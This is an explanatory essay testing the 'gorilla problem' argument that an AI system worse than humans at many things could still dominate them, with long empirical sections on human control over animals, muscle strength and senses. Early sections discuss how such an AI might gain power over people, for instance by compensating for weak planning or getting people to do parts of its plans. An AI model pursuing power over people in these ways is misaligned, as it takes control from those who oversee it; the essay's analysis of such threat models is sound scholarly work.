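# Human dominance despite inferior strength, speed, senses and performance on some memory tasks

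## Stating the argument

Humans decide what happens to many animals that are stronger or faster than they are, or that have keener senses. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this that one group can come to control another while being worse at many things, as long as it is better at a few that matter. If they are right, an AI system could gain power over people without first matching them at everything people do.

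The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a question set by the website Edge, denied that humanity owes its position to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He credited "the unique ingenuity of our brains", which he held responsible for complex social organization and accumulated technical, economic and scientific advances. His book of the same title (Bostrom, 2014) again contrasts the muscles and claws of other animals with the cleverer brains of humans. In the preface he adds that the human lead in general intelligence was modest, and that it compounded as each generation built on what earlier ones had achieved. He argues that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that if machine brains surpassed human brains in general intelligence, the fate of humans would depend on the machines in the same way.

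People drew this contrast long before computers existed. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Epimetheus gives the animals hides, hoofs, claws and wings until he has nothing left for man, who is "naked, unshod, unbedded, unarmed". Prometheus compensates by giving man stolen fire and skill in the arts.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the modern worry its usual name, the *gorilla problem*. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) is concerned with what he calls the problem of control, which is how to keep power over machines more powerful than their makers. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the passage in which he introduces the gorilla problem. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond the one humans allow them. The problem is whether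 humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains much more intelligent machines. Russell was still presenting it in 2025, on The Diary Of CEO's podcast episode *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*. In Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, he grants that the comparison is not exact, because gorillas did not consciously design humans. People do design AI systems, and so have some say over what those systems can do and what they aim at.

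None of these versions quite covers an AI system that is worse than people at many *mental* tasks. Bostrom's 2009 essay defines superintelligence as outperforming the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". The gorilla problem concerns machines that are substantially more intelligent than people. In a Taipei Times commentary, Edoardo Campanella describes humans as a "physically inferior, but intellectually superior species", which again includes only physical weakness. A reader could accept all of these versions and still think that a machine has to outperform people in every area of cognition before it becomes dangerous.

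Russell came closer to the uneven case in an exchange with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, yet nobody ranks squirrels above people. Kelly thought future AI systems would exceed humans in many dimensions, but "no one entity will do all we do better." One answer is to suppose a machine that leads in every dimension, as Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* does with an example from baseball. Playing center field takes running, throwing and several kinds of hitting, and a professional is plainly better at it than an amateur because he is better at each of these skills.

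Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, thinks the answer doesn't need so strong a supposition. He writes that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, and that short-term memory is an important dimension of intelligence. By Kelly's reasoning, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, which is "cold comfort" to animals that survive only because humans let them. The usual test of this kind of memory is the *masked-numeral task*, in which numerals appear briefly on a screen, blank squares cover them, and the subject must touch the squares in numerical order from memory. Because the human weakness in this example is mental rather than physical, the argument becomes relevant to AI systems that are brilliant at some kinds of thinking and poor at others.

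### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humans dominate other species.
2. Humans are inferior to those species on many traits.
3. So dominance does not require all-round superiority.
4. So an AI system that is inferior to humans on many traits could dominate them.

*Dominance* here means one group's power to decide what happens to another group that cannot do the same in return. This is narrower than power as *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines it, which is the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others". A hermit who wants little might have plenty of power in Russell's sense and dominate nobody. Dominance also does not imply malice. People who log a forest determine the future of the apes in it, even if they never think about the apes.

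The second premise compares *capability profiles*, which are lists of how well a person, a species or an AI system does on each of a set of abilities. The results depend partly on the units. A large animal may be stronger than a small one simply because it is bigger, so biologists often use *mass-specific strength*, the force or power an animal produces per unit of body or muscle mass. The number of traits on each side also depends on who draws up the list. The lack of sharp teeth, long claws and thick hide could count as three human weaknesses or as one. "Brains" looks like a single strength in Bostrom's contrast, but Bostrom uses "intelligence" for a wide range of capacities that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The argument therefore should not depend on whether the human advantages were few or numerous.

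The third step follows from the two premises. Whether the fourth follows depends on what "could" means. If it means only that being worse than people at many things does not rule out dominance, the step follows. If it means that there is a real prospect of such a system gaining power over people, the first three steps are not enough to establish it.

### Three conclusions of rising strength

People draw three different claims from the animal case, often moving from one to another without saying so. Below, *aᵢ* stands for how well group A does at ability *i*, and *bᵢ* for how well group B does.

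The conclusion, **non-necessity**, is that all-round superiority is not necessary for dominance. All-round superiority means that *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for every ability on the list. The claim that dominance requires it is universal, so it is refuted by a single pair of groups in which A dominates B although *aᵢ* < *bᵢ* for some *i*. If the first two premises are true, humans and gorillas are such a pair. The argument doesn't depend on why humans became dominant or on any fact about AI. Its conclusion removes one ground for reassurance, the thought that machines cannot threaten human control as long as there are things people do better.

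**Superiority on a few abilities is sufficient for dominance.** This claim is also universal, but the animal case has to support it rather than refute it. The claim is that there is some short list of abilities, K, such that any group ahead on everything in K dominates, however it does elsewhere. One case cannot establish that. Humans differ from gorillas in language, technology, social organization, numbers and much else, all at once, so the outcome fits many candidates for K. The claim needs an account of which abilities caused humans to dominate. A *decisive ability* is one whose possession changes who dominates, as opposed to one that merely differs between the parties.

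The careless version of sufficiency, on which a big enough lead in any ability brings dominance, is false. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Russell mentions this among the poor arguments he has heard from AI researchers, and he is right that it gives no reason to be calm about superhuman AI. Plato's myth in the *Protagoras* is more careful about which abilities matter than some modern retellings. In it, people already have fire and the crafts and can feed, clothe and house themselves, but wild beasts go on killing them until Zeus sends the means of living together in cities, because without civic art they lack the art of war. The myth is no evidence about prehistory, but it offers a serious rival hypothesis to the view that cleverness alone made humans dominant. Kelly raises a related doubt about machines in the Technium essay. He calls it "thinkism"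 to suppose that progress waits only on more intelligence, when curing cancer, for example, also takes a great many experiments in the physical world.

The sufficiency claim has a second gap. Humans were weaker than many animals, but they could walk, grip, throw and find food, and perhaps their decisive abilities were decisive only because their other abilities were good enough. Whether "good enough" is a demanding condition depends on how abilities combine. Under the *weakest-link rule*, the worst of the abilities a task needs determines overall success, however strong the others are. *Compensation* avoids this limit by making up for a weak ability with a strong one, a tool or a helper. For example, a person with a spear and four companions has compensated for poor teeth. How far compensation can go in general is an open question, and much of the dispute about AI depends on the answer.

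**As a forecast, the argument claims that a given uneven AI system would in fact dominate people.** Evidence about animals is not enough to support this claim. One would also have to know the system's capabilities and its *jaggedness*, meaning how far they are above human level in some areas and below it in others. Russell gave two simple examples in 2022, a search engine that remembers very well but cannot plan and a chess program that plans very well but cannot remember. He concluded that a single scale of intelligence does not apply to machines and that there will be no one moment at which AI overtakes people. Princeton CITP likewise expects machines to pass humans gradually, in one dimension after another, with a long period in which each is better at something. A forecaster would have to identify when in that period the danger begins, if it begins then at all. They would also have to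 consider the system's goals and its access to the world, since ability alone does not give it control.

### The main reply

Many readers will object that humans are superior in the abilities that matter. If a chess champion loses to her opponent at arm-wrestling, nobody infers that physically weaker players win at chess. Similarly, a gorilla's strength and a dog's sense of smell have little bearing on which species controls the other, so including them in the second premise adds nothing to the argument. On this view, the animal case shows only the obvious point that irrelevant traits don't determine control.

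The reply is a good one, and Bostrom himself makes a point that supports it. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) observes that machines already have superhuman strength, speed and stamina. They have had these traits for a long time without governing anyone. A crane is an odd comparison because it has no aims of its own, but the example fits the view that these traits never determined which side dominates.

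One reply accepts that dominance does not, strictly, require superiority in every ability, but holds that it requires superiority in each ability that matters. Russell's chimpanzee example challenges this reply, because if short-term memory is an important part of intelligence and humans are worse at it, then humans dominate despite being worse at something one would have expected to matter. A defender can answer that this kind of memory turned out not to matter, and that may be right. But if that answer is always available, "the abilities that matter" just means "whatever the winners were better at", and the reply becomes true by definition and cannot be used to predict the next contest. To avoid this, a defender must identify the decisive abilities from evidence other than the outcome, a task that belongs with the history of how humans gained their position.

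People worried about AI also dismiss some abilities as irrelevant when it helps their case. The natural answer to the calculator argument is that arithmetic is not one of the abilities that matter. Both sides therefore accept, or should, that only certain abilities determine who dominates, but this settles very little about machines.

Suppose two people agree that humans came to dominate gorillas through large-scale cooperation, technology that accumulates over generations, and long-term planning. They may still disagree about an AI system that is excellent at technical work but poor at long-term planning. One concludes that it lacks a decisive ability and so poses no threat to human control. The other expects it to compensate by dividing long plans into short pieces or by getting people to do the parts it does badly. They could also disagree about whether the system is really poor at long-term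 planning or only did badly on one test of it.

Or they could disagree about whether the old list applies at all. An ability may decide a contest when only one side has it, as with human language, but matter much less when both sides do. The list could also have new entries. Bostrom pointed out in 2009 that artificial minds would be easy to copy, and that each copy could start with all the knowledge its predecessors had gathered. No human ever had that advantage over a gorilla, so the animal case doesn't show how much it would matter. Nor does it show how opponents would fare if they saw the contest coming, could talk to each other about it, and had built the other side.

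So the dispute comes down to questions of fact, each of which depends to some degree on the answers before it:

1. Do humans really dominate other species in the sense defined above, and are there species they do not dominate?
2. On which bodily traits and which mental tasks do other animals beat humans, and by how much once the comparison is fair?
3. Which human advantages were decisive?
4. When does a strength, a tool or a helper make up for a weakness, and when does the weakest-link rule hold?
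5. What do the capability profiles of present AI systems look like?
6. Would a profile of that kind be enough to gain power over people, who can organize and respond?

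## Checking that humans dominate other species

Humans clearly dominate gorillas, but the first premise is about other species in general. Most species are small, and many of them live in people's homes, fields and bodies even when people don't want them there.

Showing that humans dominate other species requires evidence of control. One group controls another when its choices determine the other's numbers, where its members live and move, and whether they survive, while the other group has little such influence over it. A good sign of control is that the outcome changes when only one side changes its policy. Great whale numbers, for example, have changed with human decisions in which the whales had no say. Industrial hunting devastated the whales, mainly in the middle of the twentieth century. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that their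 numbers have made a very partial recovery since governments banned commercial hunting about 40 years ago.

A species can be abundant without dominating others. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combines hundreds of studies into a census of all living matter, measured in gigatons (billions of tons) of carbon so that differences in water content don't affect the comparison. Humans total about 0.06 gigatons. The world's termites total about 0.05, and so does a single species of Antarctic krill, but krill don't control what happens to people.

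Killing on a large scale isn't control either. Spiders kill 400 to 800 million tons of prey a year, according to *An estimated 400–800 million tons of prey are annually killed*. That is between one and two times the weight of all living people. But spiders cannot decide to spare the flies in one valley and eliminate those in the next.

Livestock outweigh people, at about 0.1 gigatons, because people breed them, feed them and fence them in until slaughter. Their large total mass is therefore evidence of human power over them, whereas a species' abundance would usually be taken as evidence of its own power.

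### The weight of wild mammals

Wild mammals on land and at sea total about 0.007 gigatons in the same census, so people and their livestock together outweigh them more than twenty to one. These figures are rough, and Bar-On and colleagues give a fivefold uncertainty for animal biomass as a whole.

Greenspoon and colleagues (2023) made a closer count in *The global biomass of wild mammals*, estimating the total body weight of livestock at about 630 million tonnes, humans at 390 million and wild marine mammals at 40 million. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where the team works, gives about 20 million tonnes for wild land mammals. The team had population data for 392 land species, about 6% of the total according to Scientific American, and used a machine-learning model to estimate the rest.

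Santini and colleagues objected to this reliance on reported population totals. They instead multiplied locally measured densities by the size of each species' range, which gave 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that researchers mostly study animals where they are plentiful, so local densities tend to exceed the average across the range. Santini's method would imply that eastern gray kangaroos outnumber people in Australia 20 to 1. The reply is persuasive, but the dispute matters less here than it does to ecologists, because even if those 158 species weigh 55 million tonnes, livestock outweigh them more than eleven to one.

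The change in biomass over time is better evidence of human control than the present ratio. According to an update the Weizmann Institute of Science announced in 2025, the biomass of wild mammals fell from about 200 million tonnes in 1850 to 60 million today. Over the same period, the biomass of domesticated animals rose by 400% and that of humans by about 700%, so wild mammals did not keep human numbers down.

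Claims about the more distant past are less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that wild land mammals have about a seventh of the biomass they had before the large-animal extinctions of roughly 50,000 to 3,000 years ago, to which humans contributed, but they warn that pre-human values are very difficult to estimate. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that media and advocacy groups have largely ignored this warning.

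*Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* gives a better view of how human decisions about land affect wildlife. It compares the medium and large mammals now living at 73 sites in a dry forest region of Brazil with those predicted by models of each species' historical range. The total weight of mammals per site has dropped by 77% on average, and the sites with the most left match the existing protected areas. The match may be partly due to governments putting parks where wildlife had already survived, but it still fits the idea that large mammals in the region persist mainly where people let them.

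Some measures of human scale are weak evidence of dominance. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the total mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. The figure for people is about 4,000 gigaton-kilometers, roughly 40 times the total for wild land mammals, birds and land arthropods together. Ron Milo, whose laboratory did the work, said in the Weizmann Institute of Science announcement that the measure "reveals the true balance of power on Earth". That overstates it, because the figure for marine animals is about 30,000, and they do not dominate people. The decline in the marine figure, from about 80,000 in 1850, is more relevant to human control, since Rosenberg and colleagues attribute it primarily to commercial fishing and whaling.

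### Killing and fear

In *The Unique Ecology of Human Predators*, Darimont, Fox and colleagues (2015) compared people with other predators. They gathered 2,125 estimates of annual exploitation rates, the share of a prey population that a predator removes in a year. Humans killed adult prey at up to 14 times the median rate of other predators.

The top figure comes from fishing, and the results on land are mixed. Science News' *Seeing humans as superpredators* reports that people kill about 6% of adult grazing mammals a year, which is close to what wild carnivores take. But people kill large carnivores at 9 times the rate that other predators do, mostly for trophies or to remove competitors, according to the Raincoast Conservation Foundation's *The human super predator revealed* (2015). This is the study's strongest evidence for the first premise, because large carnivores are among the animals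 best equipped to kill a person.

Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, counted species instead of deaths, using data from the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the main global list of threatened species. People use 14,663 of the 46,755 vertebrate species they examined, or 31%. Over matching geographic ranges, people exploit between about 5 and 300 times as many vertebrate species as each of 19 other predators.

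"Use" here includes catching animals alive for the pet trade, and the assessors consider human use a threat to only 39% of the species used. The number of species used also depends on which humans are counted. Darimont and colleagues cite an analysis of about 800,000 kill records from present-day subsistence hunters, which found 504 prey species. So these figures show the dominance of industrial societies with global trade more than that of humans in general.

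Having power over animals also doesn't mean that people use it as they would wish. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* puts the region's consumption of wild meat at 1.10 million tonnes in 2022. An earlier estimate put the total mass of mammals in its forests at only 2 million tonnes in 2000. Hunting on that scale threatens communities that have few other sources of meat. Their hunters have power over the animals' survival, but no one can limit the hunting enough to make the supply last.

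Wild animals behave as if people were the greatest danger around. In an experiment published in 2023, Zanette and colleagues played recordings of people and of lions to 19 species of wild mammals, including giraffes, leopards, hyenas, zebras, rhinoceroses and elephants, in Greater Kruger National Park in South Africa. In all but one species, the animals ran more or fled faster when they heard people than when they heard lions. On average, they were twice as likely to run from people. *Fear of the human ‘super predator’ in native marsupials and introduced deer*, which summarizes the experiment, gives a median ratio of 2.1 for similar comparisons between people and leopards, cougars, bears, dogs or wolves.

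An animal that runs from an approaching person may be reacting to sudden noise or movement rather than to a predator. *Ungulates' Behavioral Responses to Humans as an Apex Predator* treats this as an open question and recommends studying it with playbacks. The Kruger design partly controls for this, because a recording of lions is also a sudden noise. Real hunters have a similar effect. In *Human hunters are no substitute for vanishing apex predators*, prey avoided hunters more strongly than they avoided dholes (Asian wild dogs), Asian golden cats or clouded leopards.

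Animals' fear of people is only indirect evidence of human dominance. It can drive animals away from food or water, which gives people some influence over where the animals live. But animals can also fear things that have little power over them.

### Where control runs out

Most of this evidence comes from vertebrates, which are a small part of life on Earth. In the census by Bar-On and colleagues, bacteria alone hold about 70 gigatons of carbon, roughly a thousand times as much as humans, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten. About 90% of this bacterial carbon is deep underground, where people have little influence over it.

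Some animals that live around people are awkward cases for the claim that humans dominate other species. Mosquito-borne malaria still kills more than half a million people a year, despite a century of drugs, insecticides and drained swamps. House mice and brown rats have spread across most of the world, and people have cleared rats from many islands but never from a continent. Wild pigs have the widest range of any large mammal except humans, according to *Biotic and abiotic factors predicting the global distribution and population density*, partly because people introduced them far outside their native Eurasia and North Africa. Conservationists now list them among the world's 100 most harmful invasive species. People greatly changed the fate of all these animals by giving them transport, shelter and food, but have not been able to undo the change at will.

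Pathogens similarly benefit from human strengths. The planes that put humans far ahead of birds in the movement figures also carry viruses. According to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, faster and heavier traffic in people, animals and goods makes disease agents and their carriers more likely to circulate.

The relationship between people and mosquitoes or viruses is better described as one where neither side dominates. A virus can kill millions of people, but it can't choose which ones live or make sparing them conditional on what they do.

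These exceptions don't affect the non-necessity conclusion, which needs only one pair of groups, but they count against the claim that superiority on a short list of abilities is sufficient for dominance. Humans surpass mosquitoes in language, technology, planning and practically every other mental ability that might be decisive, yet they still don't control them. A list that guarantees dominance would have to include something more, perhaps how fast the other side breeds or how hard it is to find.

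People sometimes defeat a pathogen completely. In 1980 the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated after a worldwide vaccination campaign. The virus had no natural host except humans, so it could not return from another species once people stopped infecting one another. Two laboratories hold the known stocks, and governments decide whether to keep them.

The victory over the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals, was less secure. Females generally mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring (Texas Public Radio, *New World screwworm infestations rise to 12 as parasite spreads in Texas*, 2026). The United States rid itself of the screwworm in 1966 by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies. The campaign later extended through Mexico and Central America, with a barrier in Panama to stop the fly from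 moving north again.

The outbreak surged in Panama in 2023, and the fly then spread back through Central America and Mexico. American officials reported the first case on June 3, 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *New World screwworm in Texas* (2026). KEDT's *New World screwworm cases surge to 79 across Texas, New Mexico* (2026) records that detections fell sharply in August and September. They then climbed, and by November 29 the Department of Agriculture had confirmed 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them in November, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026).

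That is a small number for a country with tens of millions of cattle, and the sterile flies that officials are again releasing may well work a second time. But the fly regained part of its range without becoming any more capable. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization lists more animal movement, illegal livestock trade and gaps in surveillance among the causes, all of which result from what people did or failed to do. People therefore have to keep working to maintain their dominance over some species.

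### One person and one leopard

An unarmed person who meets a leopard at night does not dominate it, because the leopard will decide most of what happens. But leopards were among the animals in the Kruger experiment, and their future as a species depends heavily on where people farm, hunt and set up reserves. If a leopard kills a villager, the other villagers can send for someone with a rifle, whereas leopards cannot organize anything comparable against a village.

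So the premise has to be about groups. An individual shares in the group's power only to the extent that they have weapons, vehicles, companions, or knowledge that other people collected. A contest between an animal and a person who has none of these is a poor test of whether humans dominate that animal's species, whichever wins.

Modern human societies, with their tools and institutions, dominate most large land animals and the great whales. They also dominate some smaller species, in certain cases only with constant effort, but there are many pests and pathogens they do not dominate. "Humans dominate other species" is therefore too broad, but the narrower claim is enough for the argument because the animals whose strength, speed or senses people usually envy are mostly large vertebrates.

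## Comparing strength, speed, endurance and senses

A cheetah can outrun a person and a gorilla would win a wrestling match with one, but how far humans fall short depends on how the comparison is made. It can use absolute figures or figures per unit of mass, averages or records, and tests of a single muscle or the whole animal. It can also set humans against one species or against the best species at each trait. These choices make a large difference for chimpanzees, whose estimated strength ranges from about equal to a human's to eight times as great.

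### Chimpanzee strength

After a chimpanzee mauled a woman in Connecticut in 2009, experts told reporters that chimpanzees are five to eight times as strong as people. Slate traced the claim to the biologist John Bauman, who went to the Bronx Zoo in the 1920s with a dynamometer, a device that measures pulling force, and fed a rope from it into the cages. Suzette, a former circus chimpanzee, pulled 1,260 pounds (about 570 kilograms). In 1926 Boma, then the largest chimpanzee in captivity, pulled 847 pounds with one hand. Bauman also tested the football team at the South Dakota college where he taught. No player could pull more than 500 pounds with both hands, and only one could pull more than 200 with one hand.

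Suzette's and Boma's pulls were records by unusual animals, and later scientists criticized Bauman's way of measuring them. Bauman thought agitation had helped the apes. His claim was also milder than the one that circulated in 2009. According to Papers Past's *Apes and Men*, a 1926 newspaper report, he estimated that a chimpanzee was three or four times as strong as "a husky farm lad".

In 1943 Glen Finch, of the Yale primate laboratory, tested the arm strength of eight captive chimpanzees and found that an adult male pulled about as much as an adult man. The chimpanzee was still stronger for its size. Gizmodo gives 45 kilograms as a typical adult weight, and a chimpanzee of that weight that matches a 70-kilogram man pulls about 1.6 times as much per kilogram. In tests in the 1960s, chimpanzees were up to twice as strong as humans, pound for pound.

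*Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* (O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the available tests and found that chimpanzees perform about 1.5 times as well as humans on average, relative to body mass. The published estimates varied widely, and Brian Umberger says in UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee 'Super Strength' and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution* that reaching a single number took a lot of analysis of differences between subjects and procedures. Matthew O'Neill told Gizmodo that in many of the earlier studies, people pulled about as much as chimpanzees or jumped with similar power before correction for size.

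Bozek, Wei and colleagues (2014), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes*, found a wider gap. They had 42 people, 5 chimpanzees and 6 macaques pull on adjustable weights. Relative to body weight, the people pulled little more than half as much as the other primates. The human group included five university basketball players and four professional climbers, whereas the animals had grown up in captivity and never trained.

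Bozek and colleagues warn that they could not control how hard the animals tried. The commentary *Jocks versus Geeks* adds that the apparatus may have given some species better leverage. A pulling test also uses the arms, where chimpanzees carry much more of their muscle than humans do. Marino, Sibson and Lieberman (2022), in *The evolution of human fatigue resistance*, put forelimb muscle at 16% of body mass in chimpanzees and 9% in humans, and hind limb muscle at 24% and 38%. A test that used only the legs might have narrowed the gap, although bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, also outjump people.

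Dividing by body mass also biases the comparison in favor of small animals. A muscle's force depends mainly on its cross-section, which grows with the square of an animal's length, while mass grows with the cube. Among animals of the same build, force per kilogram is therefore proportional to *M*^(−1/3), where *M* is body mass. A person shrunk from 70 to 45 kilograms would pull about 16% more per kilogram, so part of the chimpanzee's 1.5-fold advantage probably comes from being smaller. An 8-kilogram macaque with human muscle and human proportions would pull about twice as much per kilogram as a 70-kilogram person, which is roughly the whole gap in the pulling test.

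Mass-specific strength is the right measure for finding out whether chimpanzee muscle differs from human muscle, but absolute strength is the better guide to who could overpower whom, because body size matters in a fight. Finch's chimpanzees and men were about equal in absolute strength. Gorillas, bears and elephants are stronger than people in absolute terms, largely because they are bigger.

### Why human muscle is weaker for its size

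Muscles are made of long cells called fibers, which come in two main types. Fast-twitch fibers produce more power than slow-twitch fibers but tire much sooner. O'Neill and colleagues tested single chimpanzee fibers and found that they contract much like human fibers of the same type. But about 67% of the chimpanzee fibers were fast-twitch, compared with about 40% in humans, according to Gizmodo.

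Chimpanzee fibers are also longer. A longer fiber has more contractile units end to end, so it shortens faster and, because power is force multiplied by speed, can produce more power. When O'Neill and colleagues used the fiber types and lengths in a computer model of a whole muscle, the chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times the maximum dynamic force and power of a human muscle of similar size. This figure is lower than 1.5 partly because the model includes only the muscle and leaves out the animal's other features, such as its large arms.

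A rough calculation shows how much the mix alone could contribute. Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025), in *A Comparison of the Force-Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*, give fast fibers about four times the power of slow ones, volume for volume. If a slow fiber has a power of 1, then:

- chimpanzee muscle, 67% fast: 0.67 × 4 + 0.33 × 1 = 3.01
- human muscle, 40% fast: 0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 1 = 2.20

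The ratio is 1.37. It is close to the model's 1.35 partly by luck, because the calculation ignores fiber length and assumes that both fiber types reach peak power at the same speed. The ratio is also sensitive to the human figure. Marino and colleagues list samples of human thigh muscle with about 31% to 52% fast fibers, which would give ratios from 1.56 down to 1.18.

Degens and colleagues tested whether ape muscle fibers are more powerful than human ones, comparing 49 bonobo fibers with 85 human fibers. The bonobo fibers produced less force per unit of cross-sectional area and had a lower top speed, but their force fell less steeply as they contracted faster. These differences canceled out, so power per unit of volume was about the same. All the bonobo fibers came from one old female that had died of heart failure, while the human fibers came from healthy young men, so the comparison could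 understate the power of bonobo fibers. Still, the result agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found in chimpanzees.

The evidence on the mix of muscle fibers conflicts. O'Neill and colleagues sampled three young male chimpanzees. Bozek and colleagues examined nine adult chimpanzees and could not distinguish their fiber mix from that of humans. If Bozek and colleagues are right, the standard explanation of chimpanzee strength is wrong, but chimpanzees are still just as strong.

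O'Neill and colleagues propose that over the past seven or eight million years, natural selection made human muscle less powerful but better at repeated contractions that use little energy. Because space in a muscle is limited, fibers suited to endurance take the place of fibers suited to power. Human leg muscles also have short fibers packed side by side, which lets them exert a lot of force but limits their speed and range of movement. According to Marino and colleagues, chimpanzees have to activate about twice as much muscle as humans do for each meter they travel. In an interview with Science Update, O'Neill said that humans, rather than chimpanzees, seem to be the outliers in mass-specific muscle performance.

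This trade-off between power and endurance is easy to miss when comparing people, because some are better athletes overall. Marino and colleagues describe an analysis of 600 world-class decathletes in which those who did well in one event tended to do well in the others. Among decathletes of similar rank, however, those who were better at the 100-meter sprint, the shot put and the long jump tended to be worse at the 1,500-meter run.

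### Sprinting, eyesight and hearing

Humans are slow compared with some other animals. Slate claims that a chimpanzee on four legs can easily outrun a world-class sprinter, though it gives no timings. The gap is better documented for cheetahs. Usain Bolt, the fastest sprinter on record, reached about 45 kilometers an hour, while tracking collars on wild cheetahs have registered a top speed of about 93. The collared cheetahs typically peaked nearer 54 kilometers an hour during a hunt, which is still faster than Bolt.

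Human eyesight is good by mammal standards. Researchers measure its sharpness in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white stripes a viewer can tell apart within one degree of the visual field. People with excellent sight can distinguish about 60 in good light, and a wedge-tailed eagle about 140. Cats and dogs can distinguish only around 10, although cats see much better than people in dim light. Eagles are useful for finding the upper limit of animal vision, but comparing people with them can wrongly suggest that human eyesight is poor.

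Whether another animal hears a wider range of sound than humans can depend on the unit. A healthy young person hears from about 20 to 20,000 hertz (vibrations per second). Dogs hear up to about 45,000 hertz and mice to more than 80,000, so both have a far wider range in hertz. But pitch is usually measured in octaves, each a doubling of frequency. Humans hear about ten octaves, slightly more than dogs, while mice hear only five or six because they are nearly deaf to low sounds, including much of human speech. A mouse's hearing suits the high-pitched calls of other mice, and it would be odd to call human hearing worse for missing them.

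### Smell

The belief that humans have a poor sense of smell comes more from 19th-century anatomy than from tests of smell. McGann (2017), in *Poor human olfaction is a 19th-century myth*, traces it to the French anatomist Paul Broca, who in 1879 classed humans among the animals that do not rely on smell. Broca had noticed that humans have large frontal lobes, a small olfactory bulb (the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose) and an ability to choose how to respond to smells. In 1890 William Turner relabeled the group as animals whose apparatus for smelling is "relatively feeble". Later scientists took this label as a finding about human ability. Before McGann, Shepherd (2004) challenged this view in *The Human Sense of Smell*.

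The anatomical case for a weak human sense of smell depends on how the olfactory bulb is measured. The bulb takes up about 0.01% of a human brain and 2% of a mouse's, but in absolute terms the human bulbs are much larger, at about 60 cubic millimeters compared with 3 to 10 for the mouse. McGann thinks the number of nerve cells in the bulb is a better guide than either figure. Across a varied group of mammals, that number differs by a factor of only 28, even though the heaviest animal weighs 5,800 times as much as the lightest. In this ranking, men come just below mice, and women between guinea pigs and macaques. Correcting for size makes little sense here, because a larger animal needs more nerve cells to control its muscles but has no more odors to detect.

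Gene counts are better evidence of a human disadvantage in smell. Humans have about 390 working genes for odor receptors, and mice have about 1,100. McGann replies that the human olfactory bulb has many more of the small clusters that process signals from receptors, about 16 for each type of receptor compared with 2 in rodents. It isn't clear how far this extra processing can make up for having fewer types of receptor, so comparing the species requires testing their sense of smell directly.

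Most of these tests measure the threshold, the lowest concentration of an odor that a subject can detect. *Olfactory Sensitivity for Six Predator Odorants* reports that mice were significantly more sensitive than people to four of the six substances and less sensitive to the other two. In *Olfactory sensitivity for mold-associated odorants in CD-1 mice and spider monkeys*, the ranges of mouse and human thresholds overlapped for all eight mold odors. For six of them, the lowest average threshold for a human group was below that of the most sensitive mouse. But the human figures came from earlier studies that usually gave only averages, so the two species could not be compared statistically.

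Results for limonene, a citrus odor, show how unreliable comparisons between laboratories can be. *The effect of odor enrichment on olfactory acuity* reports mouse thresholds for it more than 15 orders of magnitude below published human ones, and uses such low thresholds to argue against the claim that human smell is comparable to that of rodents. But in *The behavioral sensitivity of mice to acyclic, monocyclic, and bicyclic monoterpenes*, mouse thresholds for monoterpenes, the family of plant chemicals that includes limonene, are relatively similar to human ones, though often somewhat lower. Differences between the noses of mice and people can hardly be the main cause of such a large disagreement between studies. Training, motivation and equipment probably matter more.

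McGann told Rutgers, his university, that human smell is "just as good" as that of rodents and dogs. This goes further than his review, in which he says that humans do better than dogs and laboratory rodents on some odors and worse on others. A detection threshold for one pure chemical also measures only part of the ability to track a scent. Following a scent across a field requires a nose near the ground, constant sniffing and an interest in the trail. McGann notes that people can follow scent trails outdoors, but *The Human Nose Knows More Than We Think*, in Scientific American, points out that police officers do not track escaped criminals that way. They use dogs, which is good evidence that a practical gap remains, even if nobody can measure it with a single number.

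### Where human bodies do well

Humans are good at covering long distances on foot. Marino and colleagues report that chimpanzees walk 2 to 4 kilometers a day on average and gorillas typically less than 1, while hunter-gatherers in the tropics average 9 to 15, often carrying food or children. The primatologist Richard Wrangham told them that chimpanzees never run more than about 100 meters, and that the longest walk he ever saw them make was 11 kilometers, after which they rested for a full day. Daily distances partly reflect how far away the food is, but chimpanzees also have small, thick-walled hearts that cannot sustain a high output for long. They are faster than humans over short distances and slower over long ones, which probably explains why Gizmodo reports that humans outrun chimpanzees while Slate reports the opposite.

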